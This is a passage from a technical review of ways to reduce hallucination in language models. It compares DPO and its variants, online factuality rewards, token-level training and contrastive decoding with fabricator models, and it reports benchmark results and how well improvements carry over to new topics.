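where T is the number of claims and F the number with support. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 19 earns 0.6, or 0.7 if the judge prefers it. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

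| Training | Precision, % | Supported claims | Preferred, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then online, precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then online, precision and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DPO matched online training on precision, and the model stated more supported facts than before training. But GPT-4o mostly preferred the model from before training. An answer can contain more true claims and fewer false ones and still be worse if it drifts away from the question. In an early online experiment, for example, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

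Most of DPO's disadvantage probably comes from what the training rewarded rather than from its use of fixed pairs. Online training on precision alone also scored below 50% in the last column. Adding the judge's preference to the reward recovered 10.9 of the 16.6 points that separate DPO from the best online version. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not try DPO on pairs that a judge had also screened for relevance, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

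Unlike the reward in Wang and colleagues' experiment, their precision-only reward did not shorten the answers, possibly because of the extra 1 in the denominator. An answer whose only claim is correct scores just 0.5, while an answer with 19 claims, all correct, scores 0.95. Under the all-or-nothing reward, both answers score 1.

Online training used about 16,000 checked answers, four for each of about 4,000 questions, while building the DPO pairs took about 40,000. But checking has to keep up with online training, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to cut VeriScore's time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. The language models that did the checking ran on 32 graphics processors, compared with 16 for the DPO run itself. The study used VeriScore, in two implementations, for both training and grading, and no human checked the answers.

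Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a wider gap. They trained Qwen3 reasoning models and built their DPO pairs in nearly the same way, choosing from eight answers per question instead of ten. They compared DPO with two online rewards, one based on VeriScore and one of their own. Their own reward scores an answer 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. An answer of "I don't know" scores 1. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results in per cent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general instructions over a fixed competitor's.

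| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Online, no contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

DPO had similarly sized effects on long answers in the two studies, 8.5 points here and 11.9 points beyond fine-tuning in the other. The results differ for online training, which was hardly better than DPO for precision in one study and more than twice as effective in the other. They also differ for usefulness. Here DPO reduced it only a little, while the VeriScore reward reduced it a lot, and Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the model had learned to write in safe generalities. They attribute DPO's small effect to its fixed data, in which even the preferred answers contain errors. Both teams were presenting their own online method, so neither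 had much reason to get the most out of DPO.

The no-contradictions reward removed false claims without removing many true ones. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%.

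The model did not learn new facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required it to guess, it answered 20.6% of the PopQA questions correctly after online training, compared with 20.2% before training and 18.6% after DPO. The online training mainly changed when the model committed to an answer. Wang and colleagues found the same limit when their models wrote biographies from memory. The share of biographies with no unsupported sentences stayed near zero under every reward.

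This kind of reward still needs a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. When that penalty was too weak, Chen, Asai and colleagues' training also produced short, uninformative answers, and a stronger penalty prevented this. It may also matter whether the reward penalizes unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, since Wang and colleagues penalized both and their model's answers lost more content.

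For long answers from memory, training on preference pairs now looks less effective than online methods, though it takes less compute. Newer papers increasingly use online methods as baselines. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses the VeriScore reward and the no-contradictions reward as its reinforcement learning baselines. But the evidence against pairs comes from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and pairs remain attractive where scoring fresh answers takes too much compute. *PretrainRL* (2026) uses DPO to correct facts during pretraining because online rewards would be too inefficient for so much knowledge. Researchers are also still modifying DPO itself. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), for example, adds true-or-false labels to ordinary preference pairs.

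### Labels for single tokens

DPO and these online rewards both have the credit problem because they judge whole answers. In a pilot study on financial questions, *BALTO* (2026) reports that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of the average response from Qwen3-8B, or about eight tokens in 300.

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, label every token instead. This requires knowing exactly where the errors are, so they return to constructed falsehoods, using FAVA, a collection of model-written texts with inserted errors. If an edit changed "November" to "October", then "October" is labelled bad and the words around it are labelled good.

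Huang and colleagues' method, TOPL, attaches a small classifier to one of the model's intermediate layers and trains it to predict whether each token is good or bad, given the document and the text so far. The training also adjusts the layers below through LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each layer's output. They then discard the classifier, merge the corrections into the weights, and let the model write summaries as usual, even though TOPL never trains it to generate text.

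Training a model only to classify can also change how it writes, because LoRA changes the layers the model uses for both tasks. For a hidden vector h, LoRA adds a few terms of the form v(c · h) to a layer's output, so the layer adds v in proportion to how far h points in the direction c. If training makes c · h respond to signs of an error, adding v can steer the model away from the error while it writes. This account fits measurements on Qwen3-8B, where the directions c separated good tokens from bad ones with an average AUROC of 0.75 after TOPL, compared with 0.63 after DPO.

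Huang and colleagues tested the models on 11 collections of documents not used in training. MiniCheck scored how well the document supported each sentence of the new summaries, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Same method, one label per summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Imitation of true summaries | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
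| Unlikelihood on bad tokens | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |

TOPL came first on two models and second to the unlikelihood loss on Llama. It beat DPO by 0.6 to 2.8 points. On held-out texts from FAVA, however, DPO beat TOPL on Gemma, 84.8 to 81.2. DPO's learning rate was at least 100 times lower than TOPL's. DPO usually needs a low rate, but this one may have been too low for LoRA, in which case the comparison understates what DPO can do. Shorter summaries do not explain TOPL's results, since on Gemma its summaries were slightly longer than those of the model trained by imitation.

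These tests measure faithfulness to a document, so they leave open whether token labels would help a model that answers from memory. Huang and colleagues did find good evidence that the contrast between good and bad tokens matters. Qwen did clearly worse when trained only on good tokens than when trained on a similar number of tokens, half of them bad. The ratio of good to bad tokens made little difference as long as both were present.

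Assigning the labels at random substantially lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma, as one would expect if the models learn from the labels. Qwen, however, still wrote more faithful summaries than before training, so some of its improvement under TOPL may be unrelated to which tokens were false.

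## Can a model trained to fabricate help another tell the truth?

Most of the methods so far change the weights of the model that writes the answers, but contrastive decoding leaves those weights unchanged. A developer trains a second model, the fabricator, on false text, which raises the probability of that text only in the fabricator. The developer then runs the two models side by side and lowers the score of each word to which the fabricator gives a high probability.

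Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to make text more fluent, using a smaller model as the second model. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) replaced the smaller model with one trained on falsehoods and called the method induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD).

### Subtracting one model from another

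At each step, both models read the prompt and the text so far, and each gives every possible next word w a probability. ICD combines the two into a score

F(w) = β log p(w) − log q(w)

where p is the first model's probability, q is the fabricator's, and β sets how much the first model counts. The program then turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. With β = 1, a word's new probability is proportional to p/q. The table works through three prompts, with invented numbers and only three possible words for each.

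| Prompt | Next word | First model, p | Fabricator, q | p/q | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.78 |
| | Sydney | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| | Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| | Lyon | 0.03 | 0.049 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| | purple | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10.00 | 0.86 |
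| The capital of Turkey is | Ankara | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| | Istanbul | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| | Izmir | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The method works as intended in the Australia example, where the fabricator has learned the common mistake. In the France example, both models give the correct answer a high probability, and "purple" scores highest only because the fabricator gives it an even lower probability than the first model does. A fabricator keeps most of the grammar and common knowledge from its pretraining, so the subtraction penalizes these along with the errors.

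ICD therefore uses the plausibility cut-off from the original contrastive decoding. It considers a word only if the first model gives it at least α times the probability of that model's most probable word. With α = 0.1, the threshold in the France example is 0.096, and only Paris meets it.

The cut-off doesn't help with Turkey, because Istanbul's probability is well above the threshold of 0.06. Ankara, the true answer, scores lower than Istanbul because the fabricator gives it a higher probability than the first model does, even though the fabricator has learned no error here. Raising β to 2 would put Ankara ahead again, by 0.48 to 0.42.

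### What ICD achieved

Zhang and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B as the first model and made the fabricator from the base version, which has only been pretrained. For TruthfulQA, they trained the fabricator on 10,000 of HaluEval's false answers. For biographies, they trained it on 3,500 true biographies from Wikipedia that ChatGPT had rewritten. They told ChatGPT to change every fact but keep each biography about the same person.

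The TruthfulQA test was multiple choice, so the models scored ready-made answers instead of writing their own. The main measure, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the best true answer scores higher than every false one. ICD raised it from 37.6 to 46.3. With the same 7-billion-parameter fabricator, the 70-billion-parameter chat model went from 37.7 to 51.0. Subtracting the 7-billion chat model from the 13-billion one lowered MC1 from 37.8 to 28.2, so a difference in size alone did not produce the improvement.

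Another comparison makes the false text look less important. Subtracting the untouched base model, which had no training on falsehoods, raised MC1 to 41.8 and achieved nearly half of ICD's gain, probably because a base model already assigns high probability to TruthfulQA's imitative falsehoods.

Zhang and colleagues describe the number of false samples as small, and they also tried far fewer than 10,000. They asked the chat model 1,000 questions, and human experts identified 294 hallucinated answers. Using a fabricator trained on those answers gave an MC1 of 39.2, and using one trained on 1,000 of the synthetic errors gave 39.1. They conclude that real errors may be more effective per sample. But both fabricators gave lower scores than the untouched base model, which gave an MC1 of 41.8, and the same was true on the other two TruthfulQA measures. Training on a few hundred or a thousand falsehoods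 apparently made the base model less useful for subtraction.

The gain was smaller when the model had to write biographies, where factual precision rose from 63.8% to 66.3%. The model made 46.6 claims per biography (45.7 before) and answered 36.1% of the prompts (37.5% before), so the gain did not come from saying less. GPT-4 judged ICD's biographies more factual for 32 of 80 people and less factual for 17. In one example, ICD corrected the birth year of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov from 1904 to 1900. When the researchers reversed the subtraction to favour the fabricating model's words, the output said that Chuikov graduated from the "University of Chuikov" in 2031.

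Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model directly on 3,500 true biographies, and its precision was only 28.7%. That model answered 99.5% of the prompts, presumably including many about obscure people whom the chat model had declined to describe, so the two models' precision figures don't cover the same people.

### Does the fabricator know enough kinds of error?

Guo objects that a fabricator trained on particular types of error tends to reproduce only those. If it was trained only on swapped dates, the subtraction will penalize false dates but not an invented cause of death. The Turkey example suggests that the subtraction could also do harm wherever the fabricator assigns the truth a high probability.

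ICD's results only partly support this. A fabricator trained on false news summaries gave an MC1 of 45.2 on TruthfulQA, close to the 46.3 from one trained on false answers to questions. The gap was wider on MC2, the share of probability assigned to true answers, where the scores were 63.7 and 69.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that false summaries help least because they contradict an article, whereas TruthfulQA tests facts about the world.

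Mixing more kinds of false text into the training data did not help ICD. In *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained ICD's fabricator on 30,000 false answers, dialogue replies and summaries from HaluEval. MC1 fell to 41.7, although the other two measures hardly changed.

Three groups have instead changed how the fabricator learns or what it works with. The table gives their TruthfulQA results with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the first model. MC3 is the share of true answers that score higher than every false one.

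| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| Minus the untouched base model | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| DHI (penalizes correct tokens) | 41.9 | 72.6 | 45.0 |
| RCD (adversarial perturbation) | 50.1 | 74.4 | 48.0 |
| CDT (truthful and hallucinating comparators) | 50.7 | 76.0 | 51.0 |

### Penalizing the truth instead of rewarding errors

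DHI, Guo's method from January 2026, trains the fabricator on true text and discourages it from giving the right answer. In principle, the fabricator can then substitute any error. Penalizing every token made training collapse because HaluEval's right answers are so short. GPT-4o therefore first expanded each answer into a full sentence, and filtering left 9,196 training examples. The loss treats the answer's tokens differently from the rest of the sentence. Training also hides these tokens from the words that follow so that the penalty doesn't disturb the rest of the text.

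It is unclear how hard this pushes the fabricator away from the truth. Guo describes the loss on correct tokens as negative, but the printed formula amounts to −α log p, with α = 0.05 in the best run. That formula still rewards the right answer, at a twentieth of the usual strength.

The comparison with ICD is also uncertain. Guo lists ICD's MC1 as 40.5, almost six points below the figure Zhang and colleagues report, and DHI beats only the lower one. DHI is ahead on MC2 and MC3 either way. In Guo's tests, restoring the ordinary loss lowered the average of the three measures from 53.2 to 51.4, so the new loss seems to help. DHI reached 68.1% precision on biographies, but Guo describes training that fabricator on 3,500 falsified biographies, as ICD does, so this result may not test whether a fabricator can be trained without ready-made errors. Guo did not measure whether DHI's fabricator makes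 a wider range of errors.

### Perturbing the examples

Sheng and colleagues kept the false answers and disturbed the input. Their method, RCD, first calculates which small shift in the input's word vectors would most reduce the probability of the false answer:

r = −ε g/‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the false answer's log-probability with respect to the word vectors, and ε is the size of the shift. The fabricator then trains on the original and shifted examples with equal weight, and has to produce the same false answer for both. Replacing the calculated shifts with random ones gave an MC1 of only 38.3, so the direction of the shift matters.

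Sheng and colleagues say the fabricator learns more diverse hallucinations this way. But the false answers don't change, so it may instead learn to repeat the same errors in more situations, which could also be useful.

The results in the table somewhat overstate RCD's performance, because Sheng and colleagues report the best of four training sets and three sizes of shift for each benchmark. RCD scored 50.1 on MC1 when trained on false summaries, but only 43.1, less than ICD, when trained on false answers to questions, the data that Zhang and colleagues used. Sheng and colleagues also gave the fabricator 1.6 times the weight of the first model, whereas ICD weighted the two equally on this test.

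They also tested short questions for which the model had to write its own answers. On TriviaQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 46.5% to 50.9% with ICD and 51.2% with RCD. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries, it rose from 23.5% to 26.2% with ICD and 26.6% with RCD. Subtraction therefore seems to help with ordinary facts, but the perturbation adds almost no further benefit there. RCD's clearest advantage outside TruthfulQA was in choosing the true continuation of 236 expert-written texts, where it was right 78.8% of the time and ICD 68.6%.

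### Adding a truthful comparator

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, use three models. Their method, CDT, makes the new probability of a word proportional to

p(w) × t(w)^β / q(w)^γ

where t is the probability from a comparator trained on true answers, and β and γ set the strength of the two comparators. They trained both on about 40,000 instructions covering questions, dialogue, summaries and general requests. Each comparator contains four sets of LoRA corrections, called experts, and a small gate mixes them according to which of 32 clusters of training prompts the new prompt most resembles. A request for a summary can then bring up different errors from a question about history.

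Removing the fabricator lowered the MC1 score on TruthfulQA from 50.7 to 39.5, while removing the truthful comparator lowered it only to 48.4. On a test of recognizing hallucinations in dialogue, however, removing the truthful comparator hurt performance more.

Yang and colleagues also removed one type of training data at a time, which bears directly on Guo's objection. Scores on each of the four tests fell most when the matching type of data was missing. But without any question-answering data, the MC1 score on TruthfulQA was still 48.1, so most of the gain came from errors in other kinds of text.

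CDT's largest gain was on XSum summaries. Their score on FactKB, an automatic check of factual consistency, rose from 38.8 to 73.7, although ICD had already reached 70.3. When asked directly whether a text contained a hallucination, the three-model system was right 50.2% of the time on dialogue and 46.8% on general requests, which is about as accurate as guessing.

The same paper includes a rare comparison with preference training, in which DPO on the same true and false texts raised MC1 only from 37.6 to 38.0. This is weak evidence that subtraction makes better use of false text than DPO does, because Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and because answer length gives DPO an easy way to tell HaluEval's true and false answers apart.

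### The cost of running two models

Contrastive decoding has to run a second model for every word, whereas preference training adds no computation once training is finished. In the peer-reviewed version of the ICD paper, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that the two models can run at the same time without any loss of speed, but they also report a latency about 1.6 times the normal one. Sheng and colleagues measured 138 seconds for ordinary decoding and almost three times as long for ICD (402 seconds) and RCD (385 seconds). CDT has to run three models. A smaller fabricator needs less computation but is less effective, with an MC1 of 43.0 for one of 1.3 billion parameters. Contrastive decoding also needs the main model's full list of probabilities, so it can't be used with proprietary models that don't reveal them.

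ICD may also weaken a model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found almost no change on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. But Sheng and colleagues found that ICD lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, from 54.8% to 49.8%, while RCD left it unchanged.

### Why the first model has not learned anything

The method leaves the first model's weights unchanged. If the developer switches off the fabricator, the model in the example gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 again. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 13 points on MC1 from a fabricator a tenth of its size, without any further training.

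The gain suggests that the first model already gave many true answers enough probability for a correction to bring them to the top. Subtraction cannot supply a missing fact. If neither model has learned a person's birthday, both spread their probability over many dates, and the ratio p/q favours whichever date the fabricator happens to give little probability. A developer would have to train the first model on the corrected answers to build the improvement into it, which none of these four groups did.

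In contrastive decoding, transfer to a new topic therefore shows that the fabricator's errors on that topic resemble the first model's closely enough for the subtraction to work. This can happen even if neither model has become better at telling true from false.

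## Does the training carry over to new topics?

Developers can't write pairs for every fact users might ask about, so contrastive training needs to reduce errors on topics the pairs never mention. MixCL improved less on unseen conversation topics than on seen ones. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, improvements carried over between biographies, plots and medical terms, but the models gave less detail and declined to answer more often. Since 2024, several groups have tested preference training the same way.

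### From biographies to other questions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on biographies of celebrities. Each model wrote several biographies per person, FActScore ranked them, and this gave about 2,700 pairs per model. The researchers tried DPO and four related algorithms, then tested the models on 44 new biographies and three other sets of prompts:

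- FAVA has 100 requests for longer explanations, for example of the company Hypermarcas.
- FPQA has 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize).
- KUQA has 946 short questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

The table shows the DPO results as percentages, with factual precision in the first two columns and accuracy in the last two. The single-fact pairs are a remedy described below.

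| Model and training | New biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, biography pairs | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2, with single-fact pairs added | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3, untrained | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3, biography pairs | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3, with single-fact pairs added | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

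FAVA is the cleanest test of new topics because the model still has to write a long answer. DPO on biographies raised precision on FAVA by 2.0 points for Llama 2 and 3.2 for Llama 3, compared with 5.2 and 5.6 on new biographies. Roughly half of the improvement therefore carried over, though 100 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

The other two sets change the task as well as the topic, and the results are worse. Accuracy on short questions fell under all five algorithms for both models. On false premises, Llama 2 improved under every algorithm, while Llama 3 got worse under four of the five. Yuan and colleagues report a largest performance drop of 8.47%, but this figure matches an average over all four tests. On false premises alone, the same model's score fell from 82.9% to 47.3%.

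### Too little change or harmful change

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results. One is under-alignment, in which training hardly changed the model's behaviour outside biographies. The other is over-alignment, in which the model learned some irrelevant feature of the preferred biographies, such as vague praise, and applies it where it does harm.

To decide between them, Yuan and colleagues measured how much training had changed the model's choice of words. For example, if the trained model wrote "Hypermarcas is a Brazilian company", they gave the untrained model "Hypermarcas is a" and checked where it ranked "Brazilian" as the next word. If the untrained model ranked it lower than the trained model did, the word counted as shifted. In Llama 2's answers, shifted words were about three times as common in biographies as in FAVA explanations, so they blamed under-alignment.

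That explains why FAVA improved so little, but not the losses elsewhere. The test counts changes whether they are good or bad, and the comparison used Llama 2 on FAVA, where precision had gone up. Llama 3 lost 27 points on false premises under DPO, which is hard to reconcile with behaviour that barely changed. Over-alignment seems a more likely cause of that loss. A model that has learned to write confident biographies may point out mistaken questions less often.

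### Pairs about single facts

Their remedy, APEFT, adds preference pairs that each cover one fact. ChatGPT splits the training biographies into single statements, and the model judges each statement true or false several times, with random sampling. Statements that always get the same verdict are discarded. For the rest, the correct verdict becomes the preferred text and the wrong one the rejected text. This produced 2,063 extra pairs for each model.

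Adding these pairs raised both models' average score on the four tests under all five algorithms. But Llama 3 became less precise on FAVA under every algorithm, and its gains came mostly from questions with false premises and from short questions. Answering a question with a false premise is similar to judging statements, which the models practiced in training, so the improvement may reflect that similarity more than a better general grasp of facts.

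A control experiment also suggests that each kind of training pair helps most on the test it resembles. Yuan and colleagues replaced the true-or-false verdicts with right and wrong answers to short trivia questions about the same celebrities. In eight of ten comparisons, these pairs improved accuracy on short questions more than the verdicts had. In nine of ten, they helped less with false premises.

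As Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs to Llama 2's training, precision on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, and accuracy on short questions fell sharply.

### Masking sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, reported much larger gains on new topics. Their method addresses the credit problem by scoring sentences instead of whole answers. An annotation model, ANAH-v2, labels every sentence, and the loss becomes

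−log σ(β × A − β × B)

Here A is the sum of log(π/π_ref) over only the true sentences of the preferred answer, and B is the same sum over only the false sentences of the rejected answer. In the earlier pair of answers about Australia, the mask would remove the preferred answer's false claim that parliament moved to Canberra in 1901 and the rejected answer's true sentence about the Olympics, so neither sentence would contribute to the loss.

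The training set had 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several answers to each question, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences formed a pair. The 177 test questions shared no topics with the training set. Gu and colleagues also tested the model on 183 biographies, a task it had not been trained on. They compared their method with FactTune, developed by Tian and colleagues, on the same model.

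| Training | New topics, ANAH-v2, % | New topics, FActScore, % | Biographies, FActScore, % | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| DPO without masks | 68.4 | 23.4 | – | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 |

When scored by ANAH-v2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Mask-DPO did much better than the 70-billion-parameter version without that training, which scored 53.4%. The masks account for about nine points of the smaller model's 28-point gain. Most of the rest came from ordinary DPO on pairs that ANAH-v2 had ranked.

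ANAH-v2 may overstate the gain because it also labelled the training pairs. FActScore, which was not used to label them, shows a gain of only six points on the same questions. The number of false sentences fell by 66% according to ANAH-v2, while the number of unsupported claims fell by 13% according to FActScore. Gu and colleagues take the agreement in direction as a sign that the model had not seriously exploited the annotator. That seems fair, but the size of the gain remains uncertain. FActScore may understate it if its knowledge source covers these topics poorly, which its low scores for every model suggest. The true gain could lie anywhere between the two measurements.

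On biographies, the model removed more than half of its false claims and over a quarter of its true ones. The average biography lost 21 claims, 78% of which were false. If claims had been cut at random, about 65% would have been false, so the model was only moderately selective. FactTune reached nearly the same precision and kept almost four more correct claims per biography, so the masks may not be worthwhile for a reader who wants information.

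### Pairs from a single source

Gu and colleagues got good results only when the model being trained had written both texts in each pair. With pairs written by another model, InternLM2-7B, the ANAH-v2 score on new topics was 59.4% instead of 77.5%.

Gu and colleagues also tried to improve the preferred answers by letting Llama read a reference document before writing them. Llama wrote the rejected answers without the document. This should have made the preferred answers more accurate, but the trained model scored 39.4%, ten points lower than before training, and its FActScore fell from 19.4% to 16.2%. They suggest that the difference between the two prompts caused the drop. A more specific explanation is based on their sentence counts. The model's test answers grew from 937 sentences in total to 2,224, of which 1,347 were false. Answers written with a document probably contain more detail,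 which the model then had to invent when it had no document.

In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with short answers. They trained Baichuan1, a Chinese chat model, on factual questions from an online encyclopedia, and varied who wrote each answer in the pair. The last column shows accuracy on new questions.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Accuracy, % |
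|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 48.2 |
| Model itself | Model itself | 58.3 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.1 |
| Model with a reference text | Model itself | 18.2 |
| GPT-4 | Model itself | 5.4 |

In the last two rows, as in the others, the preferred answers are true and the rejected ones false, yet the training ruined the model. The model could lower its loss by separating two styles of writing, regardless of the effect on its answers. Using another model's texts is less of a problem if that model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on pairs written entirely by Baichuan1, accuracy reached 58.2%, compared with 58.8% for Qwen2's own pairs, but a judge found the resulting model less helpful.

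### More topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues also varied what the training set covered, using either fewer topics with all three questions on each, or all the topics with fewer questions on each.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, % | Fewer questions per topic, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| 5,364 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| 8,046 (full set) | 77.5 | 77.5 |

For the same number of questions, training on more topics gave a better score on new ones, by 4.0 points in the smallest set and 1.5 in the middle one. Gu and colleagues also point out that the score rises faster with added topics than with added questions. This isn't separate evidence, because both columns end at the same run, so the one that starts lower has to rise faster.

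The result may explain why Yuan and colleagues gained nothing from extra pairs. Those pairs were still about celebrities' lives, whereas Gu and colleagues added new subjects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used questions from 21 fields, from medicine to internet slang, and also found that more data kept helping, with diminishing returns.

### The topic graph

Gu and colleagues propose that a model stores its knowledge as something like a graph, which would explain why training on some topics helps with others. Each topic is a node, and the model links topics that it represents as similar. In this account, hallucination happens when the model starts on one topic and switches to facts about a linked one. For example, an answer about Westlife might include albums by Boyzone, another Irish boy band. Training on Westlife pairs weakens the link between the two bands. Since the link runs both ways,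 the model should also become less likely to switch from Boyzone to Westlife, even if no pair mentions Boyzone.

If this is right, training on topics close to the test questions should help more than training on distant ones. It should also matter whether closeness is measured with the model being trained, because another model would have a different graph. Gu and colleagues turned each topic into a vector, split the training topics into a group near the test topics and a group far from them, and trained Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B on each group separately. They repeated this with vectors from three sources. For the bottom row, they split the topics at random, so "near" and "far" there don't reflect distance.

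| Source of the vectors | Llama, far | Llama, near | InternLM, far | InternLM, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 68.9 | 73.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| InternLM | 69.0 | 69.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 71.3 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| Random split | 70.6 | 71.1 | 64.8 | 65.6 |

Both predictions held. The near group did better every time, and the gap was widest when a model's own vectors defined the groups (4.5 points for Llama and 2.4 for InternLM). Most of the other gaps were about as small as the gaps between random groups.

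But distance matters much less than one might expect from the hypothesis. Llama scored 49.2% before training, so even the far topics gave it a gain of almost 20 points, about four-fifths of the gain from the near ones. Most of that must come from something general, such as a habit of making safer claims or writing in a way ANAH-v2 accepts. The far topics still came from the same collection of questions, so they were fairly similar in form. Gu and colleagues also did not check whether the model's false sentences were true of neighbouring topics, which is the core of the hypothesis.

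Some indirect evidence suggests that hallucination is partly specific to a subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on neurons associated with hallucination and found an average AUROC of 0.783 within a field but 0.563 in other fields. These classifiers only detect hallucinations, so the result is weak evidence about what training on pairs would do.

### New knowledge or safer statements

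Gu and colleagues go further and claim that the training changes a model's internal knowledge, not just how likely it is to say certain things. Their evidence is a test in which each model writes up to 256 answers to every question and ANAH-v2 picks the best. If training only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up when given enough attempts. They cite earlier work on mathematics in which the untrained model did catch up.

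| Answers per question | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, % | 47.8 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Mask-DPO, % | 70.7 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 94.1 |

The gap shrinks from 22.9 points to 13.1, but it doesn't close. Gu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself must have changed.

A model that merely avoids risky statements would produce the same pattern. Suppose the untrained model writes five sentences about the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer and always names the wrong university. Its best score is therefore 80%, with the other four sentences true. If training teaches it to leave out the university, it can score 100%. The untrained model could never close this 20-point gap by writing more answers, even though training added no facts about Raumer. This can't happen in mathematics, because a solution that leaves out the answer is wrong.

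The other results mostly fit this simpler account. The average answer on new topics shrank from 5.3 sentences to 4.0. ANAH-v2 counted more true sentences after training (548, up from 461), but FActScore found 5.9 supported claims per answer both before and after, so the extra true sentences didn't add claims that it could confirm. On biographies, the number of correct claims fell. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues controlled for length to stop DPO from shortening the answers, but the filters that Gu and colleagues describe for their pairs don't control for it.

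The number of claims per sentence rose slightly, from about five to six, which counts against the simplest version of the account, that the sentences became emptier. The claims could still have become safer.

Short questions separate the two accounts better, because a model can't raise its score by leaving out the answer. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, "I don't know" counted as wrong, and the training and test questions shared no encyclopedia entries. Training on 24,000 questions still raised Baichuan1's accuracy from 48.2% to 57.4%, and Qwen2's from 56.3% to 58.8%. These gains suggest that preference training can improve recall of facts outside the training pairs, and they are better evidence of this than any score on long answers.

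The model had probably already stored the facts. Zhang and colleagues found that, before training, Baichuan1 could answer many more questions correctly with eight attempts than with one. They also used only encyclopedia entries with at least half a million views. Preference training did not improve Qwen3 models' answers when researchers forced them to guess on PopQA, whose questions are often more obscure. The training seems to help models recall well-known facts more reliably, but not to teach them facts they never stored.

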